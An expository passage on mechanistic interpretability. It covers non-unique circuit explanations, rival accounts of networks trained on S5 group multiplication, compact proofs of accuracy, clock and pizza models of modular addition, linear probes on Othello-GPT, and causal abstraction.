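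The pair and the single node both give the right output, but they suggest different mechanisms because the pair computes B from A and A XOR B. Each of those two quantities appears twice, so there are four such pairs, and they would tie for smallest if there were no node B. Hadad and colleagues show that a common search method that goes through the components once, removing each one it can, is only guaranteed to pass through a quasi-minimal circuit. They also point out that minimality depends on how faithfulness is tested and on what the researcher treats as a component.

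The choice of component can change what a circuit seems to show. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from large components of language models use mostly the same components across examples of a task, but switching those components off damages unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself. Circuits built from individual neurons are specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next.

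Even if researchers agreed on a count, they would need evidence about which mechanisms training tends to produce, because more of the same data can't distinguish between candidate explanations that all fit perfectly.

### Whether small networks mislead

Researchers have since found many circuits for the same behaviour in language models too, although these models have far more behaviour for an explanation to match than small networks do. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary". They searched for circuits that work in isolation and penalised any overlap with circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every sentence right and shared only 96 connections.

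In a series of 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues reduced these to a circuit of three connections that was still right 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. When Chen and colleagues searched separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear, they also found good circuits that contained none of the three. Whether these connections are the essential core that a simplicity standard should find therefore depends on whether we treat the sentences as one task or two.

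*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* enumerates candidates in language models on a smaller scale by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons. One question had two steps, from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying in activations from a simpler question about the film changed the answer to Simba, and in one model, four neurons were enough to do this. Across three models, the full set of 12 could change the answers to 28 questions. For 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough.

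These results are counts of circuits, and two circuits may be parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this reading. It extracted 75 circuits from five models on a sequence-copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core retained at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect separate mechanisms, as they did in small networks built to use two.

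*Explanation Multiplicity* suggests the opposite. It tried 15,840 combinations of defensible analysis settings, and 7,561 of them produced a claim about how GPT-2 handles the name task. The most common claim (41 per cent) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common (28 per cent) attributed it mainly to late layers. The two studies may disagree because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the inputs but kept the search method fixed. Neither study settles which circuit a researcher should report.

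### Stricter criteria

Méloux and colleagues suggest that stronger causal criteria, or combinations of criteria, might eliminate more candidates. One approach is to restrict the alignment maps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the most general way of matching an algorithm to a network does not guarantee any relationship between the algorithm's variables and the network's. The stricter constructive causal abstraction ties each of the algorithm's variables to particular parts of the network. This should exclude many far-fetched matches, but both XOR algorithms would still qualify in the imagined network, where every variable has its own neuron.

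Another approach is to test more inputs. Hadad and colleagues use software that can prove a circuit agrees with the network, within a set tolerance, across a continuous region of inputs. In their experiments on image models, circuits checked only on sampled inputs could stop matching the network after tiny changes to those inputs. Such proofs would remove fragile candidates, though several robust ones could remain.

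Requiring an explanation to account for every active neuron would reject both short algorithms in the imagined network and keep the longer one. That result seems right, and applying a simplicity standard first would have prevented it. But the requirement also pushes researchers back towards recording every operation.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that only one explanation fits, if they make strong enough assumptions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a high-level causal model from low-level data under a low-rank assumption, roughly that many of the low-level variables play similar roles. This assumption is still a prior belief about the system, but it is more useful than a general preference for simplicity because researchers can check whether a particular network satisfies it.

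### Whether one explanation is necessary

Perhaps researchers don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may serve equally well for predicting and controlling a network, but think this is a problem if the goal is to understand the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects a focus on prediction and control to constructive empiricism, van Fraassen's view that a good theory correctly predicts what we can observe and need not be true about what we can't. A researcher who takes this view can use a set of features to steer a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition, suggesting that researchers may need several overlapping models for different purposes.

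This reply works when the explanations agree about whatever the researcher wants to do, but they may not. Someone who disables one circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour may find that another still produces it, much as GPT-2 kept its accuracy when it lost one of the three core connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers companies that must file technical documentation under the EU's AI Act. If two competent analysts drew their settings at random from the study's range, they would file different statements 73 per cent of the time, or 59 per cent if regulators fixed the most influential setting. The study covers only one model and one task, but it shows how a choice that seems harmless in research could matter in an audit.

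Ruth and Paul can both predict their network's answer to all 256 strings, so either explanation is good enough for prediction. To change its answer to a single string, they would have to know which of them is right. Changing an entry in one of Ruth's tables would affect only strings that contain that half, whereas changing Paul's counting rule could affect almost any string.

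## Rival explanations of networks trained on group multiplication

A computer search produced the rival explanations of the XOR network, and nobody had argued for any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open *Evaluating Explanations* with a dispute between two teams of researchers over networks trained to multiply the members of a group. The teams published their accounts in 2023 and 2024. Another team then found structure that both had missed, and tested explanations by turning them into mathematical proofs.

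### Permutations, cosets and representations

A group is a set with a rule, called multiplication, that combines any two members into a member of the set, called their product. The rule must be associative, one member must change nothing, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The permutations, or rearrangements, of a few objects form a group. Swapping the objects in first and third place turns 1 2 3 4 into 3 2 1 4, and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first gives 4 3 2 1, and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, so the order matters. Four objects have 24 permutations. The 120 permutations of five objects make up the group S5.

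Six of the 24 permutations leave the object in fourth place where it is. Combining any two of the six gives one of the six, so they form a subgroup. The other 18 fall into three more sets of six, according to where they send that object. These four sets are cosets of the subgroup. One can also sort the permutations by which object they bring to fourth place, so a subgroup has both left and right cosets.

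A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their product. In S5, the group of permutations of five objects, each permutation has a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones that rearranges a list of five numbers. Rearranging a list never changes its total, and removing this fixed part leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split into smaller representations. S5 has seven irreducible representations. Another is the sign representation, in which each matrix is a single number, 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

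### Two accounts of the same kind of network

The network receives two of the 120 permutations and has to output their product, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. In its single hidden layer, each neuron adds a learned number for the left permutation to another for the right one, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then scores each of the 120 answers by a weighted sum of these outputs and picks the one with the highest score. An explanation has to describe the pattern in the learned numbers and show why the correct answer scores highest.

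Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, took representations as their basic vocabulary. On their account, the network turns the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where ρ is the representation and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If *c* is the true product, the matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

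Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence from a network trained on S5. The traces for two representations, standard and sign, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The tables of learned numbers used 17 of 120 dimensions, matching the 16 entries of a standard matrix plus the one entry of a sign matrix. The researchers could also extract the matrix of the product from the hidden neurons. Removing the parts of the network that fitted the algorithm destroyed its performance, while removing the rest did no harm and often improved it.

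In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that one neuron's 120 learned numbers took only a few distinct values, and that the permutations sharing a value formed a coset. They then compared every neuron in 128 networks with all 156 subgroups of S5. For most neurons, the numbers hardly varied within the cosets of the best-matching subgroup.

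In their account, neurons check where the product sends each object. Suppose a neuron helps to check whether the product moves the object in first place to fifth. One permutation moves that object to an intermediate place, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which of the five places it is. The other permutation moves the object in some place to fifth, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on that place. The sum is zero exactly when the two places match, so a nonzero sum rules out the move from first to fifth. The neuron outputs zero for negative sums, however, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. Checks on all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place identify the product.

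When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons without a coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. They also argued that most of the evidence for the representation account fitted their own account equally well.

The network's scores can't show which account is right, because both accounts base the scores on the same count. The trace of a permutation's five-by-five matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, and its trace in the standard representation is one less. So the trace that Chughtai and colleagues predicted for an answer *c* is the number of objects that *c* and the true product send to the same place, minus one. A network that added up coset checks would also count these objects.

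Neither account is clearly simpler. The representation account has a smaller vocabulary, but the coset account can need fewer numbers. To describe the 120 numbers that a neuron has learned for the left permutation, a researcher using representations chooses one of seven and, if it is the standard one, gives 16 coefficients. A researcher using cosets chooses one of 156 subgroups and, if it leaves one object in place, gives five values.

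### The structure both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that each network had learned a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For permutations of four objects, one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron, because every permutation of the corners matches a rotation or reflection. For S5, the permutations of five objects, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

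Each neuron is linked to two of these vectors, one for each input. To get the neuron's number for an input, one applies the input's matrix to the corresponding vector and measures how far the result lies along a fixed direction. The number is therefore a combination of matrix entries, as the representation account requires. It is also constant on cosets, because all the permutations in a coset move the vector to the same corner.

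Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's numbers follow this pattern exactly when they have both of the properties that the earlier teams reported, so for a single neuron the new account is equivalent to the two old observations combined. The new account adds that all the neurons in a circuit share the same direction, that every pair of vectors has a neuron, and that each neuron's output weights are tied to its input weights. It is also shorter, since it needs only four numbers to specify the shared direction, plus the names of two vectors and a scale for each neuron. But Wu and colleagues found it by examining the weights more closely, and a preference for the simpler of the two existing accounts would not have led them to it.

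Their account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. S5 has two four-dimensional representations that differ only in the sign of the matrices for odd permutations, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned the standard one much more often. The two are equally simple if simplicity is measured by the number of dimensions. But the smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Across the representations of S5, the order of networks' preference follows the size of these sets, not the number of dimensions.

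Sober's view requires evidence like this, about which mechanisms training tends to produce. The evidence covers only a few representations of one group, but it suggests that training can favour simplicity in one sense and not in another. The researchers had to understand the mechanism before they knew what to count.

### From an explanation to a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced a way to test explanations of neural networks and applied it to small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than running it on every input. A compact proof does this by using the explanation to prove a lower bound on accuracy.

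A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns the bound, a percentage that the true accuracy can't be below. A program that always returned zero would qualify, but its bound would be vacuous, or uninformative. A brute-force verifier runs the network on all 14,400 pairs and returns the exact accuracy, but it uses no explanation and saves no work.

Wu and colleagues built a verifier that works between these extremes. It first uses the explanation to construct an idealised network, which follows the proposed mechanism exactly. For each pair of inputs, it then finds the margin, the amount by which the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its best score for a wrong one. Writing the idealised network's scores as $\tilde f$, the margin is

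$$M(a,b)=\tilde f(ab)-\max_{c\neq ab}\tilde f(c)$$

Next, the verifier calculates an error bound, a limit on how far the real network's scores *f* could depart from the idealised ones in the harmful direction:

$$L(a,b)\ \ge\ \max_{c\neq ab}\big|\tilde f(c)-f(c)\big|+\tilde f(ab)-f(ab)$$

If the margin is larger than the error bound, the real network must give the right answer for that pair. The verifier returns the proportion of pairs for which this holds.

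For example, suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 9 and the highest-scoring wrong answer a score of 5. If each real score is within 1.5 of its idealised version, the right answer scores at least 7.5 and every wrong answer at most 6.5, so the real network is correct. If the gap could be as large as 2.5, the proof fails for this pair, although the network may still be correct.

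The explanation saves work in both calculations. The idealised network's symmetry makes its margin the same for every pair, so the verifier needs to run it only once. The verifier calculates the error bound from the differences between the two sets of weights, which avoids calculating 120 scores for each pair. Its running time grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force.

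### What the proofs found for S5

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. For most of the others the bound was near zero, and the average bound across all 100 was 50.4 per cent.

Many of the failures were informative. In some networks the neurons did not share a single direction, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound was 91.7 per cent among the 55 networks without either defect. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed that some networks worked differently.

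Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a non-vacuous bound from the earlier explanations alone. Their verifier for the coset account returned zero for every network. The account left out the exact values the neurons should learn and the constant that the network adds to each score. The verifier had to use worst-case assumptions for whatever it left out, so the error bounds were far larger than the margins. Wu and colleagues also object that the representation account treats the neurons' nonlinear step, where the matrix multiplication is supposed to happen, as a black box.

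They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, this time on networks trained to add modulo 53, where sums wrap round to zero on reaching 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and zero by itself, so the coset account can't apply.

| Intervention | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
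| Swap the tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs in both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the signs in one table | 0% | 0% |
| Add noise that raises the neurons' inputs | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise that lowers the neurons' inputs | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing each neuron's cut-off at zero with an absolute value also reduced the error in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had called this a strange property that the representation account does not predict. The effects differ in size but all go in the same direction, so these results would be likely whether or not a network used cosets. By Bayes' rule, they should hardly change anyone's confidence in the coset account. The interventions did test the coset account in the sense that a different result could have refuted it.

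### What a proof makes independent of belief

A bound from a sound verifier holds whatever the researcher believes. Someone who feeds it a false explanation gets a low bound, not a false one. This takes the judge out of the final step, and it is one reason why the Explanatory Virtues Framework of Ayonrinde and Jaburi favours compact proofs. (Jaburi worked on both papers.)

A compact proof could help Ruth and Paul, because it compares each explanation with the network's weights as well as its answers. A proof based on Ruth's explanation would check 16 left halves, 16 right halves and the 16 combinations of their results, for a total of 48 checks instead of 256. A proof based on Paul's would check each step for every value the count can have at that point, and then the final values, for a total of 60 checks if "already failed" is one of the values. If the network really counts, an idealised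 network built from Ruth's tables should differ from it so much that her bound is poor, even though her proof is shorter.

The numbers 48 and 60 depend on how Ruth and Paul set up their proofs. If Paul found an inequality that covered several values of the count at once, his proof might become the shorter one. A proof's length depends on the strategy somebody thought of, much as description length depends on the code. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifiers for both their own account and the rival coset account. They acknowledge that some worst-case assumptions in the coset verifier may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a rigorous bound is itself an informal step. A defender of the coset account might write a better verifier. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound as only weak evidence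 against one.

The method also measures the tightness of the bound and the work needed to prove it. Brute force always gives the tightest bound, while the fastest option is always a verifier that returns zero. If one explanation gives a bound of 99 per cent in two seconds and another gives 90 per cent in one, somebody has to decide how to weigh the extra accuracy against the extra second.

The tight bound supports the explanation by showing that the real network is close to the idealised one. The shortness of the proof shows that the explanation contributes to the proof, since a brute-force proof would be just as tight without one. Neither makes the explanation unique, as the imagined XOR network that runs two algorithms in succession might allow a good proof based on either algorithm.

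### Whether compact proofs have scaled

Compact proofs have not yet reached the language models that people use. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that methods based on proof and verification still work only on small models. One difficulty is that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. Another is that errors accumulate. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound after layer *l*, then

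$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If each layer could double an error, an error of 0.01 could reach 0.64 after six more layers, without any new errors.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one shared dictionary of features. The proof treats each neuron as responding to a single dominant feature and counts the influence of other features as error. In tests on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

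In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for about 30 per cent of the total influence on a neuron. A penalty during training raised this to 80 per cent, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by 20 per cent. The penalty may make proofs easier, since features that interact less are easier to verify, but it also trains the explanation to suit the proof strategy. Easier verification does not show that the model itself computes with these features.

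A related method has worked at the scale of GPT-2, on a very narrow task. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used an automatic solver to check a three-connection circuit that handles closing quotation marks. The solver proved that the circuit matched the model on the relevant outputs for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. To make this possible, Somani first removed the model's normalisation layers and replaced the attention heads involved with short programs.

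### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers had a similar dispute about modular addition, the task that Wu and colleagues used for their repeated interventions. Networks trained on it place each number on a circle. With 59 numbers, *a* sits at the angle $\theta_a=2\pi fa/59$, where the frequency *f* is the number of times the sequence winds round the circle. A 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues distinguished two ways of combining the points for *a* and *b*:

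$$\text{clock: }\big(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\big)$$

$$\text{pizza: }\big(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\big)$$

A clock network adds the angles, like turning a clock hand twice, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. A pizza network adds the two points on the circle, and the result can fall anywhere in a disc. If the points are on opposite sides of the circle, they cancel and the answer can't be recovered from the sum, so the network has to combine several frequencies. Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks with learned attention, which can weight their inputs differently from case to case, could become clocks, while networks with uniform attention became pizzas.

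McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one abstract algorithm modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the number the cosets share. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that sit next to each other when all the numbers are placed around a circle in steps of a suitable size. Each neuron narrows the answer down to such a run, and several frequencies together identify it.

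Approximate cosets let researchers use the language of cosets for groups in which exact cosets can't explain anything, but the looser concept also excludes less. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron with the wave-shaped response they assume will be active on an approximate coset, so finding approximate cosets adds little once the waves have been found. Their theory also implies that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus should be enough, which is a better test. The networks they trained on many moduli fitted this pattern closely.

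In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers later took the stronger position that the supposed clock networks are pizzas as well (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They examined a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the pizza's disc. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found that, on their measures, those with learned attention were almost indistinguishable from those with uniform attention.

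They also prove that a clock can't arise in the first layer under certain assumptions, one of which is that each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. That assumption excludes the products of sines and cosines that a clock needs, so the case against a clock depends mainly on the measurements. These seem strong for the networks studied, though the experiments cover only addition modulo 59.

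In networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first, the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and took up four dimensions instead of two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same family of solutions, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. Someone who measured simplicity by the number of dimensions would count the torus and the disc as two mechanisms.

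## An Othello network and the assumption of linear encoding

Whether a torus and a disc count as the same mechanism depends on how much a researcher may reshape the activations before comparing them. Researchers looking for a property inside a network face a similar choice, because they must pick a function that computes the property from the activations. Most use a linear function, partly because it is simple. The best-known test of this practice involves a network trained on the board game Othello.

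### Linear and non-linear probes

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. Paul expects the bracket network to hold the number of brackets still open after the sixth bracket. He could record the activations for most of the 256 strings, label each string with its count, and train a probe to predict the count from the activations. If the probe also gets the remaining strings right, the activations contain information about the count.

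A linear probe gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and picks the answer with the highest score. A non-linear probe usually passes the activations through a layer of its own neurons first. For a list of activations *x*, the scores are

$$\text{linear: } Wx\qquad\qquad\text{non-linear: } W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x)$$

where each *W* is a table of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

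Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1, and a property holds when they are equal. A linear probe can't detect this property, because any weighted sum of the activations has the same average for the two equal pairs as for the two unequal pairs, so it can't be higher for both equal pairs than for both unequal ones. A non-linear probe can detect it with one neuron that responds to two 1s and another that responds to two −1s.

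According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode properties along directions in their activations, where linear probes can find them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) places this hypothesis between a stricter view, that individual neurons have a special role in encoding information, and a looser one that allows any encoding.

### Finding a board in a list of moves

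In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as A4 or H6. They didn't give the network, Othello-GPT, the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they left every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data.

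Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. In the best layer, linear probes were wrong 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 per cent error rate of linear probes on a network with random weights. The best non-linear probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. They concluded that if the network represented the board internally, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

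Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but changed the labels. They trained probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes classified almost every square correctly.

| Probe and labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
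|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear; black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

### Colour and owner

The two sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them.

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Owner of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine |
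| Black | white | yours |
| White | black | yours |
| White | white | mine |

A disc is "mine" if it is black and Black is to move, or white and White is to move. Someone who grew up with "mine" and "yours" would define a disc as "black" if it is mine and Black is to move, or yours and White is to move. Like the definitions of "grue" and "green", these two have the same form, so their length is no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

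Linear probes can still distinguish the mine/yours vocabulary from the black/white one. If the owner is written as 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and the turn as 1 for Black and −1 for White, a disc is black exactly when the two numbers are equal. A linear probe can't detect that kind of property. If the network encodes owner and turn along separate directions, a linear probe for colour should do badly and a non-linear one should do well, as Li and colleagues found. If the network instead encoded colour and turn along separate directions, the linear probe for owner should have failed, but it succeeded.

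The rules of Othello also give a reason to expect the network to encode discs by owner rather than by colour. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. The network has to predict moves for Black on odd turns and for White on even turns. Encoding discs by owner lets it use the same procedure for both players, without needing a separate procedure for each colour or a step to convert colours to owners. This is the sort of fact about the subject that Sober asks for, and someone could have worked it out before training any probes.

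The network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to later ones, provide some evidence for the owner vocabulary that does not rely on probes. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attended only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves.

### Editing the board

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Both teams therefore edited the network's internal representation of the board and checked whether the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the output of their non-linear probe matched the board they wanted. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations in each layer.

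They compared the methods on 1,000 positions, counting as errors the legal moves the network missed and the illegal moves it predicted. When they changed the owner of one disc on the target board but left the activations alone, the network made 2.72 errors on average. The older method reduced this to 0.12 and the new one to 0.10. For erasing a disc, the averages were 2.73 without an edit, 0.11 with the older method and 0.02 with the new one.

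These results show that the network uses its internal board, but they are weaker evidence about whether it encodes discs as mine and yours or as black and white. When White is to move, changing a disc from mine to yours is the same edit as changing it from white to black, so both methods were trying to produce the same boards. The better argument for mine and yours is that a fixed direction for each square works on every turn, whereas a direction for colour would have to reverse whenever the turn changed.

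The board representation also explains only part of how the network works. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when most of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked on late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network may use both methods. Researchers who preferred a single simple mechanism would probably have missed this.

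Later studies mostly support the owner labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that guesses the board by recording where each player put a disc but never flipping any. The linear colour probe was 74.5 per cent accurate, which is worse than the baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear owner probe was 98.6 per cent accurate. Non-linear probes were 98.5 per cent accurate for owner and 89.2 per cent for colour, so the advantage of the owner labels doesn't come entirely from requiring a linear probe. However, the non-linear colour probe did worse here than in the original studies.

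The finding extends to other networks and rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear owner probes also worked in networks trained on variants of Othello, including some that had learned more than one variant. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

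### How powerful a probe should be

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the original non-linear probes, rather than the network, may have computed the board. If the activations preserve the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could in principle work out the board from those moves. Similarly, a probe that found Paul's count might have counted the brackets itself.

Li and colleagues partly guarded against this by also testing probes on a network with random weights, whose activations still preserve some information about the moves. Their best non-linear probe was wrong 25.4 per cent of the time on that network, so it evidently could not work out the whole board from an untrained network. But if the trained network encodes owner and turn, the probe probably did compute the final conversion to colour.

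Researchers who study language had argued about this problem for years. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels, such as a randomly chosen category for each word. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising them. Suppose a non-linear probe scores 97 per cent on real grammatical categories and 92 per cent on arbitrary ones, while a linear probe scores 95 and 70. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on the real categories, but its accuracy is better evidence that the network encodes them.

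In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed scoring probes by description length, which counts both the probe itself and the extra information needed to recover the labels from the activations. As with the two analysts' codes, the option that takes longer to describe gives a shorter total only if it fits better and there are enough data. A non-linear probe can therefore score worse than a linear one when only a few squares are labelled, but better once many are.

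Each method makes a vague preference for simple probes more exact, but the researcher still has to choose the arbitrary labels or the code. Pimentel and colleagues suggested measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity explicitly, which makes the choice visible but still leaves it to the researcher. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the debate was never settled and argue that it has returned in the study of interventions.

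### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Interventions seem to solve this problem, because a probe that computes a property itself gives no control over the network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) trace it to the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's. Critics replied that this allows so much freedom that the claim that a system implements an algorithm becomes trivial.

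Causal abstraction also requires the mapping to hold when someone intervenes. If τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions, then for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

$$\tau\big(\text{network after } i\big)=\text{algorithm after }\omega(i)$$

Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and then running the algorithm.

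This leaves open which translations to allow. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, one circuit checks whether A equals B and whether C equals D, then checks whether the two results agree. Another circuit stores the result for A and B and the final answer. Those two values determine the result for C and D, so a suitable translation turns the second circuit into the first. Similarly, whose turn it is and whether a disc belongs to that player determine the disc's colour.

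The alignment maps for the XOR network matched an algorithm's steps to particular neurons. More generally, an alignment map can first translate the network's internal states into new variables. The translation must be reversible, because the researcher swaps the values of some new variables and then translates back. For example, Paul's mixtures *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y* form a linear alignment map. Suppose *x* and *y* are 3 and 1 on one input, and 1 and 1 on another. Then *u* and *v* are 4 and 2 on the first input, and 2 and 0 on the second. Copying *u* from the second input into the first gives *u* = 2 and *v* = 2, which translates back to *x* = 2 and *y* = 0. The network then continues from those activations, and the researcher checks whether its output matches the algorithm's prediction.

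Researchers usually train the map to make these predictions succeed and restrict it to rotations or similar linear functions, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require that restriction. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without it.

### Why any algorithm fits any network

They prove that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that performs the task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

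- The possible inputs can be counted, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- Starting from any layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give every step of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one place to spare in each layer.
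- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Most of these are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail when a model has a large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that language models can usually still produce every word.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. On ordinary inputs, a layer can have only countably many different lists of activations, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each list its own number in every translated position, so that any one position identifies the whole input. A lookup table can then convert that number into the value of any step in the algorithm. If the step is Paul's count after six brackets, the table lists the right count for each of the 256 strings.

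Swaps join positions from different inputs into combinations that no ordinary input produces. The algorithm predicts an output for each new combination. By the third assumption, some activations produce that output, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are uncountably many of them. The map can therefore translate each new combination back into unused activations that produce the predicted output. The network then seems to follow the algorithm after every swap, because the algorithm's outputs were already built into the map.

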